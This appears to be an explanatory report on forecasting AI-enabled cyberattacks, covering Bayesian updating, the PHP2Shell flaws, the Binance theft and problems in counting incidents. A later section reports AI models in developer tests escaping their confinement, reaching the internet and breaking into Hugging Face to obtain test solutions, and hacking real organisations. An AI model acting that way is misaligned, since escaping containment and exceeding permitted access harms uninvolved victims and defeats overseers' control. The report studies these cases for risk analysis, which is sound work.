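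Some surveys of experts do not produce forecasts. *AI and the Future of National Security*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 72% of the US practitioners it surveyed in 2026 put misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats. This ranking is useful for setting priorities, but no later event could show that it was wrong.

### Questions that almost nobody answers

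A Metaculus forecast of an AI-enabled attack may come from very few people. The Metaculus question *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) shows a 19% chance of such an attack by the end of 2025, based on three forecasters. The median of three answers is one person's opinion, and one more forecaster could change it a lot.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) had one forecaster, who expected OpenAI to first report a "Critical" cyber rating in April 2027. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra that rating by the beginning of December 2026, so the forecast was at least four and a half months too late. The page looks much like others on the site, so a reader who overlooked the number of forecasters could mistake the date for a crowd's judgement.

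AI Digest's two hacking questions also appeared on Metaculus. *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows early estimates of 70.3% for Cybench and 85% for OpenAI's medium rating, from eight people each. Both were closer to the outcomes than the medians of the 421 forecasters. This is weak evidence that small groups forecast better, because the smaller groups could have seen later news and better baselines. The last figure in *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is 82.6%, almost exactly right, but people could update their answers as companies published new scores.

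A different small group made the opposite error in spring 2026, overestimating AI performance only a month ahead. The questions on Metaculus' *Virginia AI Security Initiative* closed on 31 March and covered scores at the end of April. The seven or eight people who answered expected 84.7% on a programming benchmark, 45.2% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 164 points on a combined capability index. The results were 83%, 40% and 159.

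More important questions don't necessarily attract more forecasters. On the same page, 258 people had forecast whether a coding tool would connect to a brain implant or similar device by November 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's site did better on cyber attacks, with 67 people forecasting on *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), but it has since closed to new forecasts.

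### AI systems against superforecasters

AI systems could fill this gap because they can answer any number of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a test question about whether the rate of colds would be halved by 2040. A commercial system from FutureSearch read more than 200 sources and gave a probability of 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

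The main comparison of AI and human forecasting accuracy is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half of its questions come from databases of economic figures, share prices, armed conflicts and Wikipedia statistics, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy it could not distinguish from superforecasters'. For Cassi's system, which ranked first, the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one FRI measured would appear by chance 41% of the time. This result does not establish that they are equally accurate.

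Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison were two years old, and that the superforecasters had made them in July 2024 largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) adjusts statistically for the difference in questions but accepts that this becomes less reliable with time. In one respect, though, the comparison favours the humans because, as a reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* noted, it sets a single AI system against the median of a crowd. This is less of a disadvantage for systems such as Cassi's, which already combine several models.

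Early rankings can also change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below the superforecasters by April as more questions resolved.

The market questions have a more basic problem. Before answering, forecasters see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. On ForecastBench's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

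| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for lucky successes among so many entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

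This matters for cyber risk because a model gains little by copying a price set by three people, or one. Without a price, the models FRI tested had almost no skill on these questions. They also had no access to news, so a system that searches the web should do better, but the benchmark's results don't show how much better on a subject that human forecasters have neglected.

In a more recent Metaculus test, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions from January to April 2026. The AI team scored −1.25 relative to the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the humans' narrow lead could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

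None of these comparisons gives a separate score for cyber questions. ForecastBench's databases do not cover hacking, though the platforms may have supplied a few cyber questions. Cyber security is not among the 17 subject categories Metaculus lists for its tournament, whose questions were all short-term.

Some successful AI forecasters cap their probabilities at a minimum and maximum, which would be harmful when forecasting rare attacks. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which brings together eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 38% of the winning systems in a 2025 tournament did this. The caps limit the scoring penalty when a system misreads a question. But a system with a floor of 3%, for example, would give the same forecast for an attack with a 0.1% chance as for one with a 3% chance, and the error would barely affect its Brier score.

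### Where the groups differ and who has been right

Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly gave similar answers in 2026, while the public expected slower progress and less harm. The figures on time horizons come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the panel's previous survey round.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
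|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the initial release of an AI system by 2030 | 50% | 50% | not given |
| Longest software time horizon by the end of 2026 (80% success) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Experts are more worried than superforecasters on some questions and less worried on others. Superforecasters gave the higher probability of a major AI-caused event here, but in GovAI's survey on computer worms they gave less than half the experts' probability of a very costly attack. The subject and wording of the question seem to matter more than the type of forecaster.

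Both groups have tended to underestimate AI capabilities. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. It would reach about six hours by the end of the year if it doubled every 4.2 months, as METR's earlier results implied, but all three groups' median forecasts were between three and four hours. The experts made a larger error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In an earlier study by the institute, superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

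These cases and Cybench suggest adjusting panels' forecasts of capabilities upwards, though the small Metaculus group's overestimates in April 2026 are a reason not to adjust them very far. These results do not justify the same adjustment to forecasts of harm. Respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated public concern about AI, so their errors on wider effects had no common direction.

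No group of forecasters yet has a meaningful record of predicting AI-enabled attacks. AI systems could build one fastest, because they could answer a set of questions every month, more often than many of the human panels meet. At $8 a question, a round of a hundred cyber questions with set resolution dates would cost $800.

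## Revising a forecast as evidence arrives

A forecaster who gives the illustrative question a 16% chance in December 2026 will need a different number by the spring. The probability should change when the forecaster learns something new, and also as time passes without the event happening.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a forecast. It is simplest to apply with odds, which are the chance that an event will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 16% means odds of 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19.

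new odds = old odds × P(evidence, if the event will happen) / P(evidence, if it won't)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay the same, however alarming the news is.

Suppose attackers use AI to break into an American hospital group in the first week of January 2027, but the hospitals keep running. A forecaster thinks that 60% of years with a qualifying attack would begin with a near miss like this, compared with 20% of years without such an attack. The forecaster's earlier probability for 2027 was 16%, which is odds of 0.19. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds rise to 0.57 and the probability rises to 0.57/1.57, or 36%.

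These percentages are invented, and in a real case they would be judgements. Writing them down still helps, because a colleague can dispute them. If the colleague thinks near misses would occur in 40% of years without a qualifying attack, the ratio is only 1.5 and the new probability is 22%.

### What quiet months should do

The probability in a forecast with a fixed end date should fall as months pass without a qualifying attack, because less time remains for one to happen. A forecast for "the next three months" always covers three months, so its probability need not fall. The table starts from the 0.18 expected events that correspond to the 16% estimate and assumes that no qualifying attack has happened by each date.

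| Date in 2027 | Rest of 2027, constant rate | Next three months, constant rate | Rest of 2027, rate doubling every six months | Next three months, rate doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 16% | 4.4% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 1 April | 13% | 4.4% | 14% | 3.5% |
| 1 July | 9% | 4.4% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 1 October | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

If the rate is rising, the three-month forecast should go up even in a year when nothing happens. A forecaster who believes the rate is constant but still says 16% in October, with three months left, has in effect quadrupled the monthly risk, perhaps without noticing.

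A long run of downward revisions may be correct, even though it can make a forecaster look biased. On 1 January, the constant-rate forecast has a 4.4% chance of rising to 100% by April and a 95.6% chance of falling to 12.6%. The average of these two values, weighted by probability, is 16%, the same as the forecast on 1 January.

Quiet months are also weak evidence about the rate itself. Counting half an event in the 15 months since September 2025 gives a rate of 0.4 a year, or a 9.5% chance of an event in the next three months. Three more quiet months would lower the rate to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33 a year, and the three-month chance to 8.0%. If the record covered ten years, another quiet quarter would barely change either estimate.

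### Who revises well

The best evidence on how people revise real forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of its volunteers, who worked alone on 481 questions, mostly about world politics, and could revise their forecasts whenever they liked. Half the questions stayed open for 81 days or less, close to a three-month horizon. The study measured each person's habits on one half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so a lucky run on one set of questions could not affect both measures.

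| Habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.146 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.187 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.197 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.216 |

(The study used Brier's original scale, so the table halves its scores.) The average volunteer revised once per question, by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, revised about four times, by an average of 11 points.

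Forecasters who made small revisions made more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They also scored higher on tests of reasoning. Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than others at first but much more accurate by the end. They knew more about politics, were more open-minded and clicked on more news links.

Small revisions seem to be mainly a sign of a good first estimate, so deliberately making smaller ones would not help. When Atanasov and colleagues simulated shrinking everyone's revisions by up to 30%, the final forecasts became as much as 4% less accurate. Enlarging the revisions by 20–30% made the forecasts 0.3% more accurate, so people had under-reacted slightly on average. But on another test the forecasts moved too much, except among people who made small revisions. Both results could be true if people respond too little to important news and too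 much to the rest.

Training can improve these habits. The project randomly assigned about half the volunteers to an hour of instruction on base rates, combining sources and updating. Trained forecasters were 8–10% more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to make small revisions. The smaller revisions accounted for an estimated 29% of the gain in accuracy.

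Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not apply where news arrives in a few large pieces, as in drug trials. AI may be such a field, because a single model release can overturn a forecast. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move a 16% forecast to 43% at once, and a forecaster who moved only five points to keep updates small would be under-reacting badly.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

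PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that bugs found in 2024 went unfixed because the researchers who found them thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team called Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. After Calif told the PHP Foundation, it took months of work to get patches to the largest web hosts before the public release.

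Details leaked before the release. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October. On the evening of 21 October, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reported further attempts but found no evidence of how many had succeeded.

Governments responded to two serious flaws in PHP without waiting for more evidence. Finland shut down its public government web services, and the NCSC told organisations that could not fix the flaws to consider going offline, according to BriefTea's summary of a BBC report, *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*. Britain took dozens of official websites offline, as McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*.

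The shutdowns could have been reasonable even if officials thought an attack was unlikely. If a breach would do twenty times as much harm as a day offline, a shutdown that prevents it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach that day is above 5%. Even if the shutdowns had interrupted an essential service for 24 hours, they would not have counted towards the illustrative question, which covers only interruptions caused by an attack.

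The early counts differed because they measured different things. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security firm OffSeq, reports that the firm's decoy servers recorded suspicious requests from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours. By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had also seen attackers gain control of decoy servers 35 times, but had set the decoys up to make this easy. There was still no known public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

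A forecast of mass attack should have fallen quickly during those days. Suppose that on 21 October a forecaster saw a 40% chance of one within two weeks, and thought that if it came, it had a 70% chance of starting within five days. After five quiet days the probability is:

0.40 × 0.30 / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60) = 17%

The increase in attempts was a reason to keep the forecast somewhat above that figure. On the morning of 26 October, the Delft laboratory recorded its busiest hour so far, and 171 of the addresses had begun sending code instead of just probing.

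Successful attacks followed, but on a small scale. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Greig (2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. Whittaker, who had expected a first wave of mass hacks, wrote on 30 October that none had come. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw that reopened the same route. Forecasters could lower the probability of mass hacks towards zero for the fortnight after the patches, but not for the next three months.

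By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The absence of a mass attack doesn't settle the question, because precautions may have prevented one. Whittaker attributes the absence to the early patching of large hosts and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. "A mass attack is likely if nobody acts" may therefore have been a good forecast even though no mass attack happened. Forecasters in such cases should say what response they are assuming.

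### Counting one event several times

Several articles soon covered Dream's report. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the attack "AI-assisted" and gives the total as 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives it as 24 firewalls in four countries. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, describes an "AI-enabled" campaign with two dozen targets. These three articles and Greig's almost certainly describe the same campaign, though a reader could easily mistake them for reports of four separate attacks involving AI.

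If the campaign deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5, counting it once under Bayes' rule moves a 16% forecast to 22%. Mistakenly counting it four times multiplies the odds by 1.5^4, or about 5, and moves the forecast to 49%. More coverage can make it more certain that an event took place, if the reporters checked it separately, but it is still coverage of one event.

Forecasters also have to remove evidence that turns out to be wrong. On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It retracted the link two days later, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). The search summary of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) nevertheless attributes such a break-in to the flaws and mentions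 signs of AI agents. A forecaster who multiplied their odds by 1.3 because of this case should now divide them by 1.3, which requires a record of the original change.

A headline can be exaggerated even when the story is sound. In November, a week after GreyNoise counted six successes, the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also included the claim that the exploit "ravages servers".

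Forecasters can also mistake old cases for new evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. Forecasters who first read about this case in 2027 should hardly change their forecast, because their starting estimate already allowed for attackers' growing use of AI.

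### When the decisive details are secret

In December 2026 outsiders had to revise their forecasts without knowing the most important facts. On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA described the findings as a "significant threat" to systems that keep sensitive information secret. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible if the danger is serious but not immediate.

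Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and exact timelines. They had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now aim to finish by the first half of 2027.

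The statement by OpenAI and Anthropic that their nonpublic cryptography research poses no immediate threat justifies only a small update, because officials who feared a panic might say the same if the danger were close. Actions that cost money are better evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, gives the statement more weight, reading it as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

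Suppose an outsider initially estimates a 10% chance that attackers will be able to use such weaknesses in practice within a year. The table uses invented probabilities to show how two observations might change that estimate.

| Observation | If attackers will be able to | If they won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies speed up their own move by years | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Nobody orders emergency shutdowns | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |

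Together the ratios multiply the odds by about 1.2, so the probability rises only from 10% to 12%. The hurried move and the lack of shutdowns nearly cancel out, which fits a problem that is due to become serious in years rather than weeks.

The official and company statements should not count as two independent opinions, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Bitcoin's price is also little help, since most traders presumably knew no more than anyone else. The currency relies on a kind of mathematics that the statement neither includes nor rules out. Its price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 before falling back the same day, according to The Rupture Brief.

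What governments and banks do later could be more informative. If governments bring their deadlines forward again, or banks begin replacing systems over a weekend, the forecast should rise sharply, even if they don't explain their actions.

### A working routine

Choosing indicators in advance makes forecasters less likely to overreact to headlines. Jackson and colleagues argue for measurable indicators that continuously feed into a risk model, and for numerical thresholds, so that people can tell when they are approaching one. They also find that many AI companies base their thresholds only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. A good set of indicators therefore also covers attempted attacks and actual harm.

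| | Next three months | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Working exploit code for a widely used product | Growth in models' time horizons, and the lag of open-weight models |
| Attempt | Attackers sending working code, not just scanning | Share of investigated attacks in which AI did much of the work |
| Harm | Confirmed break-ins at essential services | Yearly number of day-long outages |
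| Defence | Share of exposed machines with the latest patch | Progress in replacing old systems and weak cryptography |

The three-month and one-year forecasts depend on different indicators because attackers in the next three months will mostly use flaws and models that already exist. Over a year they will also use models that nobody has released yet, so trends matter more than any single week's news. Some events affect both forecasts, but by different amounts. For example, a new open-weight model may take attackers months to adopt, and so raise the one-year forecast much more than the three-month one.

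For each indicator, the forecaster should write down beforehand what reading would change the forecast, and by roughly how much. Every change then goes into a dated log with:

- the old and new probabilities for each horizon
- the evidence and its original source, so that repeats are easy to spot
- the likelihood ratio and the reason for it
- anything that would reverse the change

A quarterly review is the time to recalculate the base rate, subtract the time that has passed, move the three-month window forward and delete retracted evidence. Forecasters can log small revisions between reviews, since the more accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project revised more than once on a typical question, which was open for 81 days.

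A few events should trigger a review within a day or two: an outage that a government or victim blames on attackers' use of AI, official advice to take essential systems offline, a working exploit for a product that most users haven't patched, or a model passing a test that none had passed before. A second review a week later is worth scheduling at the same time, because corrections and reliable data can take days to arrive. Unit 42's retraction came within two days, and the first reliable count of successful PHP attacks took about a week.

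### The illustrative question, revised

The table is an illustration, not a tested forecast. It shows how someone who held the starting estimates on 1 October 2026 could have revised them after four real events. The likelihood ratios are judgements.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Ratio, first quarter | January to March 2027 | Ratio, year | Whole of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Starting estimate | | 3.0% | | 16% |
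| 22 October | PHP flaws public, official sites offline | 1.3 | 3.9% | 1.15 | 18% |
| 30 October | No mass attack, but one AI-assisted campaign | 0.85 | 3.3% | 1.05 | 19% |
| 1 December | AI models take over AISI's hardest network | 1.1 | 3.6% | 1.3 | 23% |
| 5 December | Companies confirm cryptographic weaknesses | 1.0 | 3.6% | 1.05 | 24% |

The PHP flaws initially raise the first-quarter forecast more than the one-year forecast, because many servers would still lack the patch in January. The quiet week that followed reverses much of that increase. For the one-year forecast, the reported campaign counts slightly more than the quiet week, because it suggests that capable attackers are adopting AI.

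The test result has the largest effect on the yearly forecast. The starting estimate already assumed some progress, so the ratio reflects only the unexpected part of the result. The institute had expected its network to hold out for much longer. The first-quarter forecast changes less because attackers may not have an open-weight model of that standard until later in the year. The cryptographic weaknesses barely affect the forecast because they threaten secrecy more directly than hospitals or power supplies.

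The yearly forecast depends heavily on the ratio chosen for the test result, which is a judgement. Raising that ratio from 1.3 to 2 would raise the forecast from 24% to 33%. On the official yardstick, this would move it from the gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely" into "unlikely".

Elapsed time has played no part so far, because neither window has opened. If January to March 2027 passes without a qualifying attack or any other news, the chance for the rest of the year will be:

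(24 − 3.6) / (100 − 3.6) = 21%

If the rate is doubling every six months, the three-month forecast should rise from 3.6% for January to March to about 5% for April to June.

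## Finding out whether a forecast was right

On 1 April 2027, someone will have to decide whether the first window of the illustrative question resolved yes or no. The 3.6% forecast can then be scored, though one score is little evidence of how good the forecaster is. Deciding the outcome and judging the forecaster are both harder for AI-enabled attacks than for elections or share prices, because people can disagree about what happened and the worst attacks are rare.

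### A real question that resolved as no

In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme run by the American research organisation RAND, similarly asked whether an AI-enabled cyber attack attributed to a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, and the crowd's final probability was 4%. The question resolved as "no" on the day it closed.

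The Brier score for that final forecast is 0.04², or 0.0016, but it overstates the crowd's skill. The 4% is the last figure before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for a new attack. Someone who had said 60% in December could also have reached 4% by the end of June. A fair test would score the crowd's December forecast, or the average over all the days the question was open.

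The written rules decided what would count:

| Condition | Enough for a yes | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial use of AI | AI-written phishing, or credible reports that call the attack "AI-enabled" or similar | Traditional methods without much AI |
| A state behind it | A formal assessment by a G20 government or a major security or technology company | Criminals or activists with no demonstrated state ties |
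| Significant disruption | For example, a two-hour outage, a forced shutdown or losses above $1 million | Pure espionage, blocked attacks, purely defensive shutdowns |
| Place | One of 19 named countries | Other members of the European Union, such as Poland and Spain |

The rule on AI is the loosest of the four, although AI use is the hardest condition to establish. Both criminals and states can write phishing emails with a chatbot, so the rule would soon cover a large share of ordinary attacks. A single adjective in a news report could also be enough to meet the rule, whereas naming the state behind an attack required a formal assessment.

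The location rule excluded Poland, whose energy grid was attacked in December 2025. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service, the FSB. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. It would not have counted in any country, because it failed and Constantin mentions no use of AI. But a successful AI-enabled attack on the same grid would also have resolved as "no", so the crowd's 4% was not an estimate of the risk to Europe as a whole.

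Some events in the spring nearly met the conditions for a "yes". OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI Tools to Steal $12 Million in Cryptocurrency* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes a state-sponsored group that used ChatGPT and other tools to write malware and build fake websites, and robbed more than 2,000 people. Another April entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), puts the year's cryptocurrency thefts at more than $600 million and reports that North Korean-linked groups used AI in major ones. These cases seem to meet the conditions on AI, state backing and financial loss, so the "no" depended on whether cryptocurrency services are "financial services infrastructure", whether the thefts impaired them, and whether they were in a G20 country. The rules' list of such infrastructure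 does not mention cryptocurrency.

In May 2025, RAND wanted its platform to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but the platform has since closed. A read-only archive remains, with 298 scored questions out of 409 published, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It charts the crowd's daily forecast for each scored question but leaves out individual forecasts. Another platform should copy the question about AI-enabled attacks and ask it every six months under the same rules to build up a record. However, a new crowd's results would not show whether the old crowd's forecasts were accurate.

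### Why AI use is hard to establish

An exploit or email that a model wrote can be identical to one that a person wrote. Investigators of a break-in usually see the commands that reached the victim's machines, and must infer who or what wrote them. The volume of activity can reveal that a model was involved. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems and concluded that an autonomous AI agent had run the whole operation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that the attack used almost a million shortened web links. But Hugging Face at first knew only that the agent came from outside. Techzine's *OpenAI test leads to incident at Hugging Face* reports that a joint investigation with OpenAI was needed to establish that the models were OpenAI's.

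Victims may not report an attack, or may not know it happened. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, points out that an employee who got malware through a fake job interview has a reason not to report it, because doing so would reveal the job hunt to their employer. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports, and expects disclosure to "arrive late and incomplete" at those that haven't.

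AI developers can search their own records, but these cover only their own models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. No company could do such a review of an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computers.

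Anthropic announced its cases on 30 July, four weeks after the RAND question had resolved, though the earliest dated from April. They would not have counted, because no state was involved. But if a state's attack had come to light that late, the question would have resolved "no" and forecasters would have been scored on that answer.

Such delays distort short forecasts most. Suppose that attacks are spread evenly over time and that each takes two months to become public. In a three-month window, only the third of attacks that happen in the first month would be public before the deadline. In a one-year window, attacks in the first ten months, or 83% of the total, would be. A forecaster who gives a 3.6% chance to a qualifying attack between January and March 2027 should lower that to about 1.2% if the question accepts no evidence after 31 March.

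### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is a difficult case, even though the company has published a detailed account. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that account. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job, interviewed him several times and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

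On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the company's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one currency, and they then moved on to others.

Segal argues that the new element was that the victim had AI, and says of the other steps that "none of it required a model". It is unknown whether the step on 20 October required one. The AI Incident Database's *Cryptocurrency exchanges* notes that Binance has not disclosed exactly how the attackers exploited the tool. If they could have reached the two developers' machines just as easily without it, AI made little difference to the theft.

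The press was characterizing the theft before these facts were available. On 30 October, four days before Binance published its account, the headline *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) already linked the theft to AI hacking. The headline *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) states the use of AI as fact, but the article says that nobody has confirmed it. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) says AI will soon make such thefts worse. By 5 November the blame had shifted to the victims. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software from plain-language instructions.

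If the RAND question had still been open, one such headline might have met its condition on AI. *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. That attribution would have met the condition on states, even though North Korea denies it. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency history, and the loss was 6,300 times the minimum. The question could still have resolved either way, depending on whether a worldwide exchange counts as part of a G20 country's financial infrastructure.

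### Models that broke in during tests

In the Binance case, people carried out the attack, and AI's role is doubtful. AI did almost all the work in the 2026 testing incidents, but nobody had meant to attack the victims.

OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, found a flaw in the software meant to confine them and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In Anthropic's three cases, models were told to retrieve hidden text from a fictional network but attacked machines belonging to real organisations.

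It makes sense to count accidents during testing, in which models broke into real systems, separately from deliberate attacks. A forecast about AI-enabled attacks is usually about people who want to steal, spy or disrupt, whereas the number of testing accidents depends on how many tests developers run and how well they isolate them. Better isolation could end the accidents without making criminals any less dangerous. There is still a good argument for counting the accidents, because the victims and the intrusions were real and the models got past actual defences, which simulated networks often lack.

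It is also unclear what counts as one event. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic found six runs across three incidents, all connected with one testing partner, Irregular. Over the four months from April to July, the annual rate is 18 if we count runs, nine if we count incidents, and three if we count everything involving the shared partner as one event. If one faulty set-up caused all six runs, they were not independent, and the lowest figure is the best estimate of the hazard rate.

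### How incident databases classify such cases

Forecasters could avoid some of this work by relying on a public database, but the two main ones count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database has human editors, who put the Hugging Face case in one entry with twelve reports attached. The editors note that they inferred the date, 11 July, from the company's account. The OECD monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically, and by 1 September it had at least seven entries on the testing incidents. Five covered the OpenAI case and five covered Anthropic's, since some entries combined the two.

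Merging reports of separate incidents can also introduce errors. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) says that Irregular managed the tests that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped. CyberScoop reports this only for Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI's test was internal.

The labels are inconsistent too. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes that break-in as "disruption of critical infrastructure". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) classes very similar cases as harm to property and includes "human or fundamental rights" among the harm types. An AI system writes these labels, and the OECD asks readers not to report them as its official views. A forecaster who searched the monitor for attacks on critical infrastructure to resolve a question would find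 the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, which few people would describe that way.

Human editors also have to make cases fit their categories. The AI Incident Database lists North Korea's government as a "deployer" in the Binance case, although the AI tool belonged to Binance. The entry makes sense if "deployer" includes someone who hijacks a system, but it would mislead a researcher counting governments' own AI systems.

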